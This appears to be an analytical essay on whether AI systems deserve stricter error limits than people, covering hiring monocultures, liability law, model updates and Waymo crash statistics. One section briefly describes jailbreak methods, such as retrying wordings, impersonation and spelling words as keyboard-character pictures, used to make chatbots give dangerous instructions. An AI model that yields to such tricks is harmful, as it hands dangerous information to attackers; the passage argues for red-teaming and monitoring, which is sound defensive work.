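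It is less certain how scattered models' errors are today. Models newer than those Schneier and Sanders described tended to do better on the Dutch word puzzles that more people solved. Amoei and colleagues cite evidence that the tumours radiologists find hard to diagnose on breast scans are also hard for AI. Critics also can't raise the first two objections at full strength against the same system. If a model's errors fall in unexpected places, they will get past safeguards designed for people, but the model is also more likely to catch what people miss.

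Users might adapt by learning where a model fails. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested how 577 Americans reacted to errors on easy and hard tasks. Participants watched an AI tool try to draw ten diagrams. It failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool, knowing each correct diagram would earn them 50 cents.

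They bid an average of 27 cents after seeing one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. Bids averaged 23 cents when the errors were on easy diagrams and 25 when they were on hard ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Anthis and colleagues had expected errors on easy tasks to put people off more, because earlier experiments had found that such errors made people think a system was less accurate.

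Participants also seem to have reacted too little to the number of errors. The expected value of using the tool is 45 cents if it succeeds 90% of the time, 35 cents at 70% and 25 cents at 50%. Between the 90% and 50% tools, the value fell by 20 cents, while bids fell by 6 cents. This comparison is rough because participants had to write their own instructions for the tool and may have doubted that they could do this well.

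The experiment measured how much people would pay to use the tool, not whether they could predict which diagrams it would get wrong. Anthis and colleagues cite research in which people often couldn't predict how an AI would do on one task after seeing how it did on another. But they also point out that people rely without hesitation on calculators, which are nothing like humans. Users need to know where a machine will fail, but those failures don't have to be the ones a person would make.

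Unpredictable errors are mainly a reason to test a model on many kinds of task and publish where it fails. They justify a lower error limit only while users don't know which answers to check.

### One flaw, many users

Suppose 1,000 libraries all receive the same 100 questions. Readers get 8,000 false answers whether each library has its own librarian who gets eight wrong or all the libraries use one chatbot that gets eight wrong. Serving more people doesn't raise a chatbot's error rate, so wide use is not by itself a reason to require a lower one.

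Using the same AI system in many places changes who gets the errors. Readers who doubt a librarian's answer can try another library, but if every library uses the same chatbot, they will get the same false answer everywhere. This could be particularly harmful in hiring, because one program could give an applicant a low rating at one employer after another.

Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, obtained data on 3.4 million people whose applications to 156 employers went through software from one company, pymetrics. The software scored applicants on how they played online games. Among people who applied for ten positions, it recommended rejecting 4% for all ten. If each application had independently had the average 41.8% chance of rejection, only about 0.02% of these people would have been rejected for all ten. That calculation ignores differences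 between positions, but Bommasani and colleagues also found that more people were rejected for every position they applied to than chance would produce. By contrast, in an earlier study, researchers sent 83,000 applications to 108 large American companies, and the results very closely matched what independent decisions would produce.

The earlier study had no data on how the companies made their decisions, so this isn't a clean comparison between software and people. The data also don't show that any of the rejections were mistakes. In a simulation by Kim and colleagues, 20 employers each used a randomly chosen language model and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with the 0.3% that random selection would produce. But if 20 employers judged applicants perfectly for the same job, they would all interview the same quarter,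 and the other 75% would get no interviews. Repeated rejection therefore shows that employers agree, possibly for good reasons.

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, object more generally that firms sharing an algorithm need not leave more candidates without jobs. Suppose two firms each hire one of three candidates. Whether the firms share one random ranking or each use their own, there are still only two jobs, so each candidate has a one-in-three chance of missing out. They add that discrimination may be easier to find and remove when there is only one algorithm to inspect.

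Hedden and Raghavan accept that several equally good algorithms would make better use of information than one, because different algorithms detect different things and give unfamiliar candidates more of a chance. Employers could keep some of that benefit by combining the algorithms into one, but Hedden and Raghavan aren't sure this is practical.

Their objection is convincing when people compete for a fixed number of places. It doesn't apply in medicine, because missing one patient's tumour doesn't help doctors find someone else's. If every hospital used the same program, a patient whose tumour it missed could go from one hospital to the next without getting a correct diagnosis. This is the problem of shared errors on a larger scale, and it justifies a lower error limit for the same reason.

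Scale can be a reason for more testing. A day spent testing a chatbot that serves 1,000 libraries protects the readers of all of them, whereas the same day spent on one librarian protects the readers of one library. It is reasonable to test the chatbot far more, even if both have the same error limit.

### Flaws that attackers can look for

An error rate describes what happens when ordinary users ask ordinary questions. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous instructions in response to one request in 10,000. Most users will never see this happen, but someone who wants the instructions can keep trying until they find wording that works, then reuse it and share it with others.

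People have weaknesses of this kind too. Schneier and Sanders note that some of the best ways to get around a chatbot's safety rules resemble tricks that fraudsters use on people, such as pretending to be someone else. Other tricks that work on chatbots would never fool a person. In one study they describe, researchers got chatbots to answer dangerous questions by drawing words as pictures made of keyboard characters. The larger difference is that a fraudster who fools one bank clerk still has to fool the next, whereas a trick that works on one copy of a model will usually work on all of them.

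A lower limit on ordinary errors would do little to stop attackers from exploiting a chatbot's weaknesses. If the chatbot failed on one request in 20,000 instead of one in 10,000, an attacker would need about twice as many attempts, which a computer program could make automatically. Developers have to hire people to attack the model before release, watch for attacks afterwards and repair weaknesses quickly. The risk of exploitation therefore justifies testing a chatbot in ways that nobody would normally test a librarian.

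Organisations can also use the fear that applicants will "game the system" as an excuse not to explain their decision-making software. In *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, Cofone and Strandburg (2026) argue that this risk is often overstated and that organisations can publish error rates without helping anyone cheat. If a lender's software wrongly rejects far more people than it wrongly accepts, or makes more errors about one racial group than another, they would presume that the lender must disclose more unless it can justify the pattern.

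### Someone to answer for the error

Another argument for strictness goes roughly like this:

1. Employers, courts and professional bodies can punish people who make serious errors.
2. Nobody can punish a model in a way that matters to it.
3. Society should therefore tolerate fewer errors from models.

A model's error rate shouldn't have to be lower than doctors' just because the model can't be punished. Fear of punishment may well make doctors more careful, but their measured error rate already includes that effect, so a stricter standard for the model would count it twice. If doctors who could lose their licences are wrong in 5% of cases and a model is wrong in 3%, the model is still the safer choice.

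Patients also want someone to explain what went wrong, pay for the harm and prevent it from happening again. These are good reasons to make a person or company answerable for the model. Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, argue that organisations can escape this responsibility by calling their systems autonomous. Engineers use the word for a system that works without instructions at every step, while philosophers who follow Kant use it for a being that can govern itself by moral principles. If an "autonomous" program deletes a company's database, the word can make the program alone sound responsible, even though people designed its training, gave it permission to delete data and decided to use it.

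Medsker and Virmani admit that blame is hard to assign when many people contribute to an error and the system acts too fast for anyone to stop it. In *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, Sharma (2025) wants to place more responsibility on individual engineers. Developers built hundreds of AI tools in response to Covid-19, some in four weeks or less, and reviewers found basic errors in how the tools had been trained or tested. Sharma proposes licensing AI engineers like doctors, so that an engineer who made such errors in a medical tool would be guilty of malpractice. That would hold engineers and doctors to similar standards of care, without requiring the tool to make fewer errors than a doctor.

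The law already treats people and products differently. Courts usually judge a doctor's mistake under the law of *negligence*, based on whether the doctor took as much care as a reasonable doctor would have. A patient who is badly harmed by a mistake that a careful doctor could have made may receive nothing. Under *product liability*, the injured person doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless, only that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm.

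The European Union's new Product Liability Directive explicitly counts software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. A product is defective under the directive if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. If a careful doctor and a defective diagnostic program miss the same tumour, the patient may therefore have a claim against the program's maker but not against the doctor.

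This asymmetric standard isn't specific to AI, since makers of toasters and medicines face the same rule. The usual justification is that a manufacturer can investigate defects, insure against them and spread the cost over its customers, while an injured customer can't. The rule also doesn't require perfection. A court could decide that people are entitled to expect a diagnostic program to match a good doctor, but not to find every tumour.

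The directive is mostly about recourse. Courts can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence, and they can presume that a product was defective if a defect is likely but the product's technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The directive covers injuries, damaged property and lost data, but not purely financial losses, so it won't help someone who pays too much tax because of a chatbot's advice. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive, with rules to help people prove fault, but later withdrew it. Medsker and Virmani cite the withdrawal as evidence that accountability is weakening.

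### Errors that one update could fix

If a hospital discovers that its doctors often miss a rare disease, it has to train each of them. A developer may be able to correct the same error in every copy of a model with one update. It seems fair to expect more of those who can correct errors more easily, so perhaps developers deserve less patience.

The chance to improve a model affects what its developer should do after someone finds an error, not whether the model is good enough to use now. Suppose 100,000 patients a year at a hospital each get one diagnosis, from either a doctor or a model. Doctors are wrong in 5% of cases, the model is wrong in 3%, and its developer expects to get this down to 1% next year. If the hospital waits for the better model, 5,000 patients will get a wrong diagnosis this year instead of 3,000. The hospital could use the model now and require the developer to meet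 the 1% target by a certain date.

Amoei and colleagues warn that an update can make a model more accurate but less useful as a check on doctors. Suppose a model is wrong in 3% of cases and its errors are independent of those of a doctor who is wrong in 5%. Both will be wrong in 0.15% of cases. Now suppose an update reduces the model's error rate to 2%, but all its remaining errors are on cases that the doctor also gets wrong. Both will then be wrong in 2% of cases, over 13 times as many as before. Amoei and colleagues therefore want hospitals to repeat the audit after every major update.

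### Lower limits, more testing or neither

The table sorts the reasons by what they can justify. It also includes the expectation, mentioned earlier, that a machine should be perfect because it is a machine.

| Reason | Fewer tolerated errors? | More testing or recourse? |
|---|---|---|
| Shared errors | Yes, if one model replaces people who would check each other | Testing for overlap with human errors |
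| Unpredictable errors | Only while users can't tell what to check | Testing on many kinds of task |
| Scale | Only if the same error follows people everywhere | More testing, because it protects more people |
| Deliberate exploitation | No | Testing by people who try to break the system |
| Nobody to punish | No | Recourse against the developer or the organisation using the model |
| Easy to improve | Not now, but the limit can fall over time | A duty to repair and retest |
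| Machines should be perfect | No | No |

The last reason supports neither kind of strictness. Users can demand perfect arithmetic from a calculator because calculators can deliver it, but no doctor, program or combination of the two can diagnose perfectly. A hospital that waits for perfect diagnosis will have to keep using an imperfect method in the meantime. The wish to see somebody suffer for an error also supports neither kind if the victim can get an explanation and compensation.

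### Driverless cars and the cost of waiting

A stricter standard can lead to more deaths if it keeps a safer system out of use. Jonathan Adkins, who heads the Governors Highway Safety Association (GHSA), which represents American state road safety offices, thinks this is happening with driverless cars. In GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, he complains that people have expected the cars to be "flawless while quietly accepting a human driving record" that includes large numbers of deaths.

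Adkins was responding to a July 2026 study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research organisation. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's driverless taxis had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin. Smart Cities Dive gives the rates between 2021 and 2024 as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reports that Waymo's rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower. Its overall crash rate ranged from 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix to 35% lower in San Francisco and slightly higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

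The human and Waymo crash figures come from different kinds of records. Carrier Management (2026) says the researchers started with 736 crashes on public roads involving automated cars from several companies, and judged that only 22% were serious enough for a person to report to the police. These included 64 crashes by driverless Waymo cars over about 50 million miles, which the researchers compared with crashes over 222 billion miles of human driving. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that inconsistencies in which crashes count as reportable may explain Waymo's smaller advantage in San Francisco. But the overall result would hold even if the researchers had missed half of Waymo's reportable crashes, because its rate would then be 2.56 per million miles, still 37% below the human rate.

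Waymo's own figures cover more driving and more serious crashes. Through June 2026, its cars had driven 271 million miles without a human driver. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance, which implies about 3 such crashes instead of about 58. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, an earlier paper by Waymo's researchers (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues), describes how they compared its cars with human drivers of the same types of vehicle on the same types of road in the same places. Deaths are still too rare to compare with any confidence, since American drivers average a little over one per 100 million miles.

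The average human driver is also a fairly low standard. The institute's president, David Harkey, notes that people may drive while impaired, drowsy or distracted. A robotaxi often replaces a sober, experienced taxi driver, and Waymo's advantage over such drivers may be smaller. Streetsblog USA calls the human standard "way too low" in a headline. If so, that is a reason to demand more of human drivers as well, and it doesn't justify a stricter standard for AI alone.

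The best-known argument against waiting comes from Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, an American research organisation. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), they used a computer model of hundreds of possible futures to compare allowing driverless cars onto the roads once they were 10% safer than the average human driver with holding them back until they were 75% or 90% safer. Allowing them earlier saved more lives in nearly all the futures, and hundreds of thousands more in some.

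Suppose a region has 1,000 road deaths a year, and driverless cars that are 10% safer could replace all its human drivers today. Cars that are 90% safer will be ready in ten years. If the region waits for them, 100 more people will die each year than if it switched now, or 1,000 over the ten years.

The argument is weakest where it assumes that early release won't delay the better cars. Suppose crashes by the first cars frighten the public so much that the 90% safer cars arrive late, while the 10% safer ones stay in use. Each year of delay would then lead to 800 more deaths, so a 15-month delay would cancel the entire benefit of starting early. Early release could also make the better cars arrive sooner, because developers learn from the miles their cars drive. Supporters of the stricter policy therefore have to argue that early crashes would cause a long delay, not just that people would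 find them upsetting.

This objection is much weaker against Waymo, because the available evidence suggests its cars are far more than 10% safer than human drivers. When its cars were driving over 4 million miles a week, Waymo estimated that they were preventing about one serious-injury crash every eight days. If that is right, taking them off the road for a year and leaving the same trips to human drivers would cause about 46 more serious-injury crashes.

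The strongest reason for a lower error limit hardly applies to cars. Most human drivers have no second driver to catch their mistakes, so a driverless car doesn't replace a pair of independent judges. A fault in the shared software could still affect a whole fleet at once, and 50 million miles of mostly uneventful driving can't rule that out. That risk is a good reason to introduce each update to a few cars first and to keep a way of stopping the whole fleet, but it doesn't justify keeping the cars off the road until they are nearly perfect.

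None of this helps a company that can't show how safe its cars are. *Rise of the machines*, the study behind the institute's announcement, stresses that its results apply only to the driverless vehicles it studied. The researchers identified 50 reportable crashes involving cars from Cruise, 10 involving cars from Zoox and 10 involving cars from other companies, but they couldn't calculate crash rates for these companies because only Waymo's mileage was available. A city that admits Waymo's cars but refuses a rival's until the rival publishes its mileage is applying the same standard to both companies.
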